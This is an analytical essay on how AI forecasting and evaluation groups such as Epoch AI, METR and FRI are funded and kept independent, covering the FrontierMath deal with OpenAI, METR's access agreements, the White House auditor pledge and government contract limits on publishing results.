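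Cultivate Labs' founder gives a similar account of the more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks he has worked with since 2006. He says that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because senior people ignored the results, and that none cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. He has an interest in clearing his product of blame. Still, his account fits Google's second market better than any theory that angry executives shut it down, because nobody there seems to have minded the forecasts enough to stop them.

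Story, who used to work for the project that produced the superforecasters, finds the talk of office politics rather self-serving. Leaders who are keen on forecasting often ask him to help set up an internal market or contest, and he nearly always advises against it. It costs at least six figures, mostly in staff time, and few employees enjoy forecasting. The questions are also too narrow. Forecasters like to answer whether North Korea will test a certain missile by a certain date, while the client wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do. Story acknowledges that he sells an alternative, but the objection about narrow questions is valid regardless.

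Koch is the exception among the three companies. Its market ran for almost five years and was still open when the study ended. No money was at stake, yet 57 of the 58 people invited took part, and they placed an average of 220 bets each. A senior manager had started the market, partly to make colleagues less overconfident. The questions were about the outside world, so the answers embarrassed nobody, and Koch had no listed shares, so insider-trading rules were less of a concern. It is also the company where a few owners could most easily insist on good information. One case isn't enough to tell which of these factors mattered, but they all fit the view that the buyer's circumstances decide whether a market survives.

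The evidence partly supports both sides. Weak demand doesn't show that forecasts are inaccurate, since some companies closed their internal markets even though these beat the experts. But it suggests that most clients had little use for the forecasts, and only in some cases because the truth was unwelcome. Yagudin and colleagues were far more certain that internal markets fail to catch on than they were of any explanation.

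An AI forecasting group that sells to outsiders avoids some of these problems. It brings its own forecasters, so the client needn't persuade employees to take part, and a forecast of chip supply doesn't make any of the client's managers look bad. But the gap that Story described remains. A company can't work out what to build just from the probability that a model will reach a certain test score by 2028, and it may prefer to pay for an analyst who can explain the consequences. That may be why Epoch's paid work is mostly reports and consultations.

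### The 2026 argument over philanthropic funding

Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the play-money site Manifold for about a year, argued that donors in the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting. The movement tries to direct money to where it does the most good, and has supplied much of the field's funding. He estimated that its donors had spent close to $100 million on forecasting. He accepted that a few speculative grants had made sense at the start. But he said donors who gamble on big successes have to stop when those don't arrive, and he could find hardly any case where a forecast had clearly improved an important decision. He suspected that funding continued because forecasting is fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

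Readers corrected some of the figures. The Swift Centre denied having received millions in grants, and Abramovitch promised to fix the error. One commenter put forecasting's share of the money for AI and other long-term causes at perhaps $10 million a year, and thought even that total required counting groups such as METR. Another reported that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025 and had recently closed. Other funds at the foundation could still make such grants, but forecasters would probably have to compete with every other kind of project.

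The strength of Abramovitch's case depends a good deal on what counts as forecasting. He mainly criticized websites, tournaments and software. A forecaster at the Swift Centre agreed that too much money had gone to large platforms, but asked why *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress that drew on forecasters' judgments, shouldn't count as a success.

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of FRI, wrote the longest reply and stated his conflict of interest at the top. He shared many of the concerns, but said that much of the field's influence on decision-makers wasn't public. He could give few details, but said FRI had informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, the rules a company uses to decide what safeguards a more capable model needs. He said it had also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at British and American agencies.

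He did offer some public evidence. Participants in a forecasting tournament run by FRI had expected AI models to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years. They had also found that progress on those tests did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. According to Rosenberg, this helped persuade Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests, and the foundation cited the tournament in its invitation. The *International AI Safety Report* and several newspapers have also cited FRI's work. Citations show that people read the research, but the invitation is better evidence because it connects a forecast to a decision. Still, FRI was only part of the reason for that decision, and the foundation funds FRI.

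Rosenberg wanted donors to compare FRI with Epoch AI or with policy think tanks, whose influence is also hard to trace. The comparison seems fair, but it lowers the standard as much as it clarifies it, since most attempts to measure what think tanks achieve had disappointed him.

One commenter mentioned AI companies "paying FRI to produce forecasts" for their safety planning. Rosenberg wrote of "focused partnerships" but gave no amounts. FRI's return for 2023 listed no fees, so any such payments either came later or didn't count as fees. If AI companies do pay FRI, the payments would be the best answer to the willingness-to-pay argument, because these companies have plenty of money and could spend it elsewhere.

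### Why confidential influence can't settle it

Rosenberg may be entirely right about FRI's private work, but a group whose advice had changed nothing could honestly say much the same, because clients are polite and advisers tend to hear about the times their advice was appreciated. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a group's private advice matters. If 90% of groups whose advice matters would report influence, and 80% of the others would sincerely report it too, then a report of influence should raise the outsider's estimate to only about 53%.

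Details would let someone ask what the client would have done without the forecast. An AI company that had already decided on stricter safeguards might commission a forecast to support the decision. The forecast would then appear in the company's documents, and the forecasters could mistakenly believe they had shaped the policy.

An outsider who knows only that a forecasting group's advice had an effect can't tell whether the effect was good. Rosenberg wrote that both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated how fast AI models would improve on standard tests. A company that relied on such forecasts to choose its safeguards might have chosen weaker ones than it needed. Nothing suggests that this happened, and FRI's private work has been mostly about biological and cyber risks, where the forecasts may be better.

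FRI has shown its funders details of its confidential cases and let them judge the value. This is much better than asking everyone to take its word, because the funders can question FRI and compare it with other groups. However, they have already given FRI millions of dollars, and a critic who thinks donors are too fond of forecasting won't accept these donors as judges.

A randomised experiment would be more convincing. The researcher on the Social Science Prediction Platform is planning one to find out how forecasts affect real decisions. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to run a similar experiment at Google by choosing at random which goals employees could bet on, but there were too few goals to detect any plausible effect. A group that advises a handful of AI companies would find it even harder to detect one.

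Forecasting groups could more easily publish how much clients pay them in total and how many come back, without revealing any client's question. A renewal would show that someone who had seen the work thought it worth buying again, which is what the two sides have been arguing about, although it wouldn't show that the advice was right or did any good.

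## Work for AI companies: paid commissions and unpaid access

Epoch AI has sold several pieces of work to OpenAI. The terms of the first sale are public mainly because Epoch had to apologise for keeping OpenAI's role quiet. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can't do its work without access to their unreleased models and internal records, so the companies can still put pressure on it.

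### What OpenAI bought

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Its questions are original mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and made a deal with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems on these terms:

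| | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | All 300 problems | None |
| Problem statements | All 300 | All 300 |
| Solutions | 250, once a planned hold-out set of 50 was ready | All 300 |
| Testing models | Can test its own | Can test any company's and publish the scores |
| Showing the problems to others | Decides | Needs OpenAI's written permission |
| Naming OpenAI as the sponsor | Decides | Needed OpenAI's permission |

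Epoch kept the right that mattered most for its public work, which was to test models from OpenAI and other companies and publish the scores, even bad ones.

Neither side has published the price. An outside commenter guessed from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. Epoch received at most about $1.06 million in fees from all clients in 2024, so the upper half of that range is plausible only if much of the money arrived in another year.

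Holding the solutions gave OpenAI an advantage over its rivals. The simplest way to use them would be to train a model on the answers. Tamay Besiroglu, who replied to critics for Epoch, wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to do this, though only verbally.

But a company can benefit without any such training. Developers try many versions of a model and keep the ones that do best, and OpenAI could run each version on FrontierMath whenever it liked. Suppose 20 versions would each solve 30% of problems like these in the long run. On a given set of 250 problems, the best of them could score about 35% by luck. If the company kept that version and reported its score, the result would be too high even though nobody had cheated. A rival that had to ask Epoch to run each test couldn't do the same. The contract made it possible for OpenAI to choose between models this way, but nobody has shown that it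 did.

### From the announcement to the apology

Epoch released the first version of the FrontierMath paper on 7 November 2024. The paper didn't mention OpenAI because Epoch had asked for permission to disclose the company's involvement but hadn't yet received it.

On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2%. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI featured the result in its marketing. Epoch, which by then had permission, revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. Epoch acknowledged this only in January 2025, after a critic complained on a public forum. Besiroglu apologised there, and Epoch then published its fuller clarification.

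More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark, reportedly for $300 to $1,000 each, and had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. According to the forum post that The Decoder summarised, most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, and they didn't know about OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Those who didn't know an AI company was involved had no real chance to refuse to help one improve its models.

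Epoch has described the contract's secrecy term in two ways. In his apology, Besiroglu wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. In its clarification, Epoch wrote that it had needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, but had been free to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company.

Both statements can be true if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but not from saying that an AI company was paying. A reader of the apology would mostly blame the contract, although Besiroglu did say Epoch should have negotiated harder. But by the later account, Epoch could have told every contributor from the start that an AI company was behind the project, and failed to. It remains unclear whether Epoch could also have told them that this company would get their solutions, which many of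 them would probably have wanted to know.

The contract also doesn't explain the whole delay. Epoch couldn't publicly name OpenAI during the six weeks between the paper and the o3 announcement. For about a month afterward, it could name OpenAI but didn't disclose who owned the problems, and it hasn't blamed the contract for that omission.

If a permission clause has no deadline, the client can delay without refusing, leaving the request unanswered until it has something to announce. In this case, OpenAI gave permission just before it had a record score to promote, though that may have been a coincidence. Still, readers who saw FrontierMath praised as a tough independent test in November had no reason to suspect that the next company to top it had paid for it.

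### How much the hold-out problems can prove

A hold-out set is a group of questions whose answers the tested company doesn't have. If a model does much better on the other questions, the company has probably benefited from seeing their answers.

In January 2025 Epoch was still developing this set, according to its lead mathematician. Besiroglu's apology, from about the same time, could give the impression that the set already existed. OpenAI had promoted o3's score on Epoch's benchmark although Epoch hadn't checked the score. The lead mathematician personally believed it, but he wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

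Epoch has since used the hold-out problems and published the results. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model. By then FrontierMath had a main set (Tiers 1–3) and a smaller set of harder problems (Tier 4).

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the test | 290 | 48 |
| OpenAI has the solution | 237 | 28 |
| Only Epoch has the solution | 53 | 20 |
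| Score where OpenAI has the solution | 52% | 25% |
| Score where only Epoch has it | 42% | 55% |

The model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had in the main set, but much worse on them in Tier 4, the opposite of the expected result if OpenAI had exploited the answers. Epoch AI found that neither difference was statistically significant.

These results make large-scale cheating unlikely, but they can't rule out a small advantage. With only 53 held-out problems in the main set, the gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. The test would probably miss a five-point advantage, which would matter a lot to companies competing for the top score. The comparison also assumes that the held-out problems are about as hard as the rest.

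OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems in the main set, including the 53 whose solutions Epoch withholds. A company with good mathematicians could work out many of those answers itself, and could increasingly use models to do this as they improve. In Tier 4, Epoch withholds both the statements and the solutions of its 20 problems, which is much safer.

### What changed in later work for OpenAI

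Epoch's relationship with OpenAI continued after the dispute. OpenAI had already commissioned the harder problems that became Tier 4. Epoch withholds 42% of those problems completely, whereas in the main set it withholds only the solutions to 18%. Critics had asked for tougher terms, but Epoch hasn't said whether their complaints led to the change.

Disclosure improved more clearly. Epoch AI promised to tell contributors to any future project about industry funding and data access before they take part. It also now discloses OpenAI's access alongside its results. For example, *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports scores for several companies' models and states that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems. Readers could not see this conflict of interest alongside the scores in November 2024.

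OpenAI also bought an audit of the FrontierMath data in 2026. On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The audit presumably led to these corrections, but Epoch lists it only by title.

An error rate of 42% is high for a benchmark that had been in use for 19 months. Some of the errors may have been minor, but a correct answer counts as wrong if the answer key is wrong. Secrecy probably made such errors harder to find. Epoch couldn't show the problems to other mathematicians without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI, its client, was the outside party best placed to check the answers. Every private benchmark has this problem to some degree, because publishing the questions would spoil the test.

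It is also a little awkward for a company to pay for corrections to a test its own models take. OpenAI can compare its models' answers with the solutions it holds, and it has good reason to report cases where a model was right and the answer key was wrong. It has less reason to look for cases where a wrong key gave its model credit. Its models' scores would then drift upwards even though every correction was valid. Epoch can avoid this by checking every problem, regardless of how any model answered.

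The newer FrontierMath: Open Problems uses questions that mathematicians haven't solved, so nobody holds the answers when Epoch sets them. The foundation Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot, and in 2026 OpenAI paid for work on a verifier, which checks whether a proposed solution is right. Access terms still matter, because a company with early access to the verifier could practise against it.

Epoch has other customers among AI companies. It did a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024 and evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. For 2026, Epoch lists a commission from Google DeepMind to evaluate the company's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, so one of OpenAI's main rivals was paying for a test on problems that OpenAI owns. Epoch could sell this evaluation only because it had kept the right to test anyone's models. If it had given up that right in 2024, FrontierMath would have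 been of little use to the public and worth much less to Epoch's other clients.

### METR's access without payment

METR refuses company money, as well as donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. It says independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising and helps keep its results accurate.

METR does accept free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens for everyday engineering are closer to a donation in kind, because they save METR money it would otherwise have to raise, whereas a company that gives tokens for testing its own model gets a test it wants. METR calls the amount significant but doesn't put a value on it.

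Access to unreleased models is worth more to METR than the tokens. If Epoch lost OpenAI as a client, it could look for another client or ask a foundation for the money, but only OpenAI can give METR access to OpenAI's internal models. In this respect, a group that depends on access may be more exposed than one that depends on fees.

METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 is a good example of what companies get in return for access. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote each company a private report and let it decide which confidential facts could be published. METR also wrote a public report on the industry, leaving out the confidential facts that the companies had not approved.

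The companies had no right to approve that public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements that had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Companies had influence earlier in the process, when each could ask METR to remove or anonymise any confidential fact about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing fact was highly relevant to its conclusions, so some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each of these choices is defensible, but together they mean that readers saw less of the evidence than METR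 did, and that the missing evidence was more likely to embarrass a company than to flatter it.

Any company could also leave the pilot without public notice, as long as it hadn't yet approved any of its confidential information for the report. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, readers would still see only the same four names. If companies with worse practices are more likely to leave, the published report will make the industry look better than it is, even if everything it says about the remaining companies is accurate.

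Letting companies leave silently also weakens the main thing that could deter them from withdrawing, which is having to explain publicly why they threw out their evaluators. METR made this and other concessions to keep good relations with the companies. Joining the pilot was voluntary, and some companies might have stayed away without the option.

METR's access restricts what its staff can say, even outside an assessment. METR (2026) published part of its confidentiality policy, under which staff should not comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Except in official communication, they should also avoid broad remarks, such as saying that no company has a model close to doing a certain task. METR also warns them that betting on a public forecasting site could leak what they know.

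These rules are sensible, but they can delay corrections to forecasts. If METR's researchers tested an unreleased model that was far ahead of the public trend, they would know that many published forecasts were too slow, but they couldn't correct them until the company released the model or gave permission. Until then, other forecasters would be relying on older data.

METR has nonetheless criticised a company it depends on. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it found that a survey Anthropic had relied on was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence. Even so, in October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and confirmed in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish its results.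 By December, METR was advertising an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

This is decent evidence that criticism doesn't automatically end access. But a company that invites outside reviews is probably more tolerant of criticism than one that doesn't, so other companies may react differently.

The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them; comparable ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

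Anthropic can revoke METR's access, and a better funding model wouldn't change that. METR still seems to be some check on Anthropic, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed the company in September to embedded evaluators, and ending the arrangement would be embarrassing. But METR has to rely on that embarrassment, which works only while people are paying attention, whereas a regulator could demand access by law.

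Anthropic's own test for independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part, but the operational part is harder because evaluators need the company to give them access. Epoch might have trouble with the rule on shares, since it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

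OpenAI's newer agreements are more precise about what evaluators can publish. It signed up METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November 2026, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. That is better than METR's pilot, in which readers often couldn't tell that anything was missing.

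Conversations with employees come under a stricter rule. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo about a fault in a safety system, Apollo couldn't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but makes it harder to publish things that only employees know. Goodfire's work is different because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work.

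### How the pressures compare

Payment and access create overlapping pressures:

| Pressure | Epoch AI and OpenAI | METR and AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | OpenAI decided when Epoch could name it | Companies decide which confidential facts METR can publish |
| Marketing | OpenAI promoted a score that Epoch hadn't checked | Companies can point to METR's involvement as a sign of good conduct |
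| Repeat business | OpenAI has returned with further commissions | None |
| Access | Early use of some unreleased models | Unreleased models, internal records and free tokens |

Secrecy did the most visible damage in the FrontierMath case. No one has shown that Epoch changed a problem or a score to suit OpenAI. People felt misled because they hadn't known who was paying and who had the answers, and prompt disclosure would have prevented most of that. Outsiders can't make the same checks on FRI's confidential work for AI companies because its terms aren't public.

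Once a research group has handed over a test, it can do little about marketing pressure. OpenAI didn't need Epoch's approval to announce the o3 score, and both benefited, OpenAI from Epoch's reputation and Epoch from the attention. Marketing pressure is common in the field. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, some of today's evaluation methods grew out of companies' efforts to advertise new models. That history may have favoured tests of what models can do over tests of what could go wrong. A group that wants more AI companies as clients has some reason to build tests that make for good announcements. Even if the results are accurate, less flattering subjects, such as how often a model writes insecure code, could get too little attention.

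A company could also commission several evaluations and advertise only the best one. Epoch's right to publish its own FrontierMath scores is a good defence against this, provided that Epoch publishes them even when the client would prefer it didn't.

Only Epoch stands to gain repeat business from AI companies, but METR also needs them to agree to its next assessment. If they refused, METR would lose no income and could still pay its staff to work on public models, but it would have to stop assessing internal ones. Epoch would lose a fee if companies stopped hiring it, but it could still publish most of what it does now because much of its work uses public data.

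Epoch receives access to AI models as well as money. It tested GPT-5.4 before release, so it could give readers a score while the model was still new. OpenAI could withhold such access from a group it had fallen out with, so ending all paid work wouldn't make Epoch entirely independent of the company.

### The White House deadline for hiring auditors

Companies may soon buy much more outside assessment. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These commitments implement an accord the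 companies signed in September.

The effect on demand could be smaller than the announcement suggests. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a small contract on 31 December. OpenAI had already presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, and Anthropic had mentioned the accord when it announced its work with METR. New orders may therefore come mainly from the other four companies.

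The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from a rule favouring accredited firms like itself, but she describes the gap accurately. Without a minimum standard, a company can ask several auditors what they would examine and hire the one that proposes the least.

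An auditor who expects this may narrow the proposal before anyone asks. Because there are only six buyers and they all know one another's auditors, a firm known for awkward findings could quickly lose much of the market. A strict firm could instead gain business if customers and the public come to trust only companies with strict auditors. For that to happen, the companies would have to publish what their auditors examined, and the accord's deadlines don't mention publishing this.

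Four weeks is a short time to hire anyone, which probably favours large firms with lawyers and standard contracts. Anthropic already uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, along with the nonprofit SecureBio. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies, and one of the people who led an outside investigation of an OpenAI incident is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Such concerns could push work towards consultants, who may have fewer friends at AI companies but would have a much stronger financial interest in keeping them as clients.

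METR refuses money from AI companies, even though they have promised to hire auditors. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes a growing trade in which companies pay for their own assessments. If METR does the same kind of work without charge, its donors cover the cost of the companies' audits, which is the subsidy that Epoch tries to avoid with its prices. Donors may still find this worthwhile, because an unpaid auditor has less to lose by writing an unfavourable report. But METR has a limited staff and can't embed a team at every company.

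For groups that do accept fees, the new market would help less than its size suggests. If each of the six companies paid Epoch $1 million a year, a 30% margin would leave it $1.8 million for other research, about a sixth of what its October 2026 grant would provide each year if the grant covers two years. Almost all of Epoch's client income would then come from the companies whose progress it is supposed to measure, with each providing a large share.

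This work would affect even a group that wanted none of it. Auditors need people who can test advanced models and interpret the results, and forecasting groups employ some of the few who can. If AI companies pay consultants well for these skills, Epoch and METR will have to raise salaries or lose staff, and their donors will get less research for the same money.

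## Government contracts and limits on publishing the results

A government, like an AI company, can use a contract to stop a group from publishing its findings. It can also classify them, which can make releasing them a crime. But governments usually reveal more than AI companies do about what they buy. Their procurement notices often list the supplier, price and task, whereas neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI has said what FrontierMath cost.

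### How governments buy forecasts

The best-known purchase was an experiment by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a tournament in which five research teams gave daily probabilities for nearly 500 questions about world events, and it compared their accuracy with a control group's. Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that Tetlock's team beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

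IARPA had little reason to prefer any particular answer, because it was paying to learn which method worked and the forecasts were judged against what happened. The team published its methods in academic journals and later released its data. But the comparison with intelligence analysts, probably the most relevant evidence on whether the agencies should change how they work, stayed secret. Tetlock and Gardner could only quote a newspaper column, which reported that the best forecasters did about 30% better than analysts who could read secret material.

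IARPA's next programme combined people with machine-learning models. One of its three teams, at the University of Southern California, won a four-year award worth several million dollars, according to *USC ISI Leads IARPA Contract for developing Hybrid Forecasting Systems* (Dawson, 2017). The team had to build a system that could handle at least 500 questions a year and test it in randomised trials against people forecasting without machine help. Dawson calls the award a contract in the headline and a grant in the text. The difference matters because contracts usually restrict publication more than grants do.

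A forecasting service for officials needs continuing funding, unlike a research programme that ends on schedule. The American platform INFER began at Georgetown University under the name Foretell. A University of Maryland laboratory and Cultivate Labs relaunched it in 2022 with seed money from Open Philanthropy, and planned to add classified sites for government users. INFER listed the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the State Department among those it supported, but did not disclose whether they paid or how much.

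RAND, a policy research institute, took over the platform, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) said it aimed to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions. It has since closed, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive page gives no date or reason. In total, 3,433 people made about 201,000 forecasts. The archive keeps the forecasters' rankings and the crowd's probabilities on 298 scored questions, so readers can still check how accurate the crowd was. The comments are gone, which will make it harder to learn why the crowd was right or wrong.

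The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act on developers of general-purpose models, bought technical help through an open tender with six lots. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists workshops, risk thresholds, regular briefings on new models and incidents, and new tests "private to the Commission" as part of the work on each type of risk. The research nonprofit FAR.AI leads the three-year work on risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with two partners and three subcontractors, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks, which runs to the end of 2028.

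Organisations that share one of these contracts each receive little money. licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), a listing of the call, put the budget at €9.33 million, slightly more than first announced. An average lot would be worth about €1.6 million, or €520,000 a year over three years. If FAR.AI's lot is average and its six organisations share the money equally, each gets about €86,000 a year, less than half of what Epoch spends per employee.

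Epoch AI lists its 2026 work for the AI Office only as "technical consultations". Neither that entry nor METR's description of its contract with the office mentions a public report. METR also lists the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) among its donors, so it has government money from both a contract with set tasks and a donation.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses AISI, consulted Epoch in 2024 and 2025. Outsiders can look for the fee in DSIT's monthly list of payments over £25,000, but the list wouldn't include what the department asked or what Epoch answered. Epoch's work for ARIA covered successive generations of AI chips and led to one of Epoch's short data reports.

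The department can award small specialist contracts without competition. According to DSIT's *Justification* (2025), it hired SaferAI to review AISI's methods of assessing risk, and awarded the contract directly because it saw no technically suitable competitor. The department was paying for a review of its own institute, much as AI companies will pay their own auditors under the White House accord.

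Larger jobs can go through a list of approved suppliers. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records a £5 million contract from July 2025 that was awarded this way. An AI order form that DSIT issued in January 2026 excludes all of the supplier's own terms, so a group that normally relies on a published policy of editorial independence would have to get that policy written into the order as a special term.

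The *International AI Safety Report* is a public assessment of AI's capabilities and risks, written by a large group of experts with UK government funding. DSIT gave Mila, a research institute in Montreal, a £720,000 contract for the 2025/2026 edition (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025). According to an earlier DSIT notice, Mila would find, employ and pay the experts, while AISI would host the secretariat. The writers therefore don't work for the government, though its staff help to run the project.

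### What can stop publication

Classification limits publication the most. A group that works with secret US data can publish only what government reviewers clear, and staff who hold security clearances may have to submit related writing for review long after the job ends. The 2009 executive order on classification forbids classifying information to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". A group that forecasts from public data is unlikely to face these limits unless it accepts secret material, after which its analysts may need permission to write about subjects they used to cover freely.

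Export controls rarely apply to a forecast of AI trends. They are more likely to apply to technical details, such as how a tester got a model to help with a weapon. US export rules exempt fundamental research that the researchers intend and are free to publish. If a group lets its client block publication, it can lose this exemption, and it may then need a licence to share controlled details even with its own foreign staff.

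The standard US defence clause on disclosure of information bars a contractor from releasing "any unclassified information" about the contract or a related programme without written approval, even if the information isn't sensitive. It exempts information that is already public and projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

That second exception comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985. Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted", and that the government should use classification if it must control them. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Epoch's public studies of computing trends seem to fit, but a private briefing for officials probably doesn't.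 A group relying on the directive should get the written determination before it signs, because the officer has less reason to grant it once work has begun.

Ownership can also block release. The usual US clause on data rights generally lets a contractor publish what it produces, but the clause for "special works" bars it from releasing or even reusing the data "without written permission of the Contracting Officer". Agencies can choose the stricter clause for reports, studies and surveys that involve no research or experimental work by the contractor. The right to publish a forecast could therefore depend on whether it counts as research. A review of other people's forecasts is more likely to fall under the stricter clause than a new survey or dataset.

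The US government began rewriting its procurement rules in 2025, and agencies adopted the new text part by part, so clause numbers and wording can differ between contracts. The quotations above follow the older standard text, but a group is bound by the version in its own contract.

European and British buyers also tend to own what they commission:

| Terms | Who normally owns the new work | Can the group publish without asking? |
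|---|---|---|
| US general data clause | The group, with broad rights for the agency | Usually |
| US special-works clause | The agency can claim it | No |
| UK standard terms for AI suppliers | The department | Not safely |
| European Commission service contract | The EU | Normally no |
| EU research grant (Horizon Europe) | The group | Yes, and it usually has to share the results |

The Commission therefore applies almost opposite rules to contracts and research grants. It has a good reason to keep the AI Office's new tests private, because developers could train their models on published questions. That reason doesn't apply to the regular briefings on new models and risks, which are closer to what forecasting groups publish elsewhere. A group could ask to publish the briefings after a fixed period.

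A department can delay a report without any formal power to do so, and delay is especially damaging to AI forecasts. Suppose a report finds that agents can complete ten-hour tasks, and the department takes nine months to release it. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still holds, agents will by then be completing tasks of about 57 hours. The report will describe AI systems far behind the current ones, even though nobody suppressed its finding.

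### British publication rules since the Sedley inquiry

*Missing Evidence* (2016), an inquiry that the retired appeal judge Stephen Sedley led for the charity Sense about Science, examined delays in publishing government research. Sedley found cases in which the government had held back research with politically awkward findings, including a study of food aid. Outsiders also had trouble finding out what was missing, because only four of 24 departments kept a database of the research they had commissioned. Sedley recommended a public register of all such research and a firm commitment to prompt publication.

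Britain's publication protocol for government social research already tells departments to publish within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version. But a department can delay the start of those 12 weeks by continuing to ask for changes. Even 12 weeks is a long time in AI. At METR's doubling time, agents would be completing tasks about 70% longer than those in the report by the time it was published.

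The government has since set up a public registry of policy evaluations, which meets part of Sedley's request. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation has also pressed departments to publish the evidence behind any figure that ministers use in public. These steps help with finished reports and quoted figures, but they don't reliably cover a consultation like Epoch's, which may end in a call or a private memo that no minister quotes.

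A register would help most with advice that a government ignored. Journalists can ask for the source when a minister quotes a forecast, but if a department never mentions an inconvenient one, nobody outside knows to ask about it unless the register lists the commission.

### Deadlines, headline numbers and embarrassment

Policy timetables limit how long anyone can spend on a forecast. McKinsey had less than two months to model the supply and demand for computing power in Britain. DSIT used the results in its *Compute evidence annex* (2025), the analysis behind its plan to expand computing. In the high-demand scenario, AI's power needs in Britain rise from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to 13.6 gigawatts in 2035. Without intervention, supply could fall 5 gigawatts short of demand by 2030.

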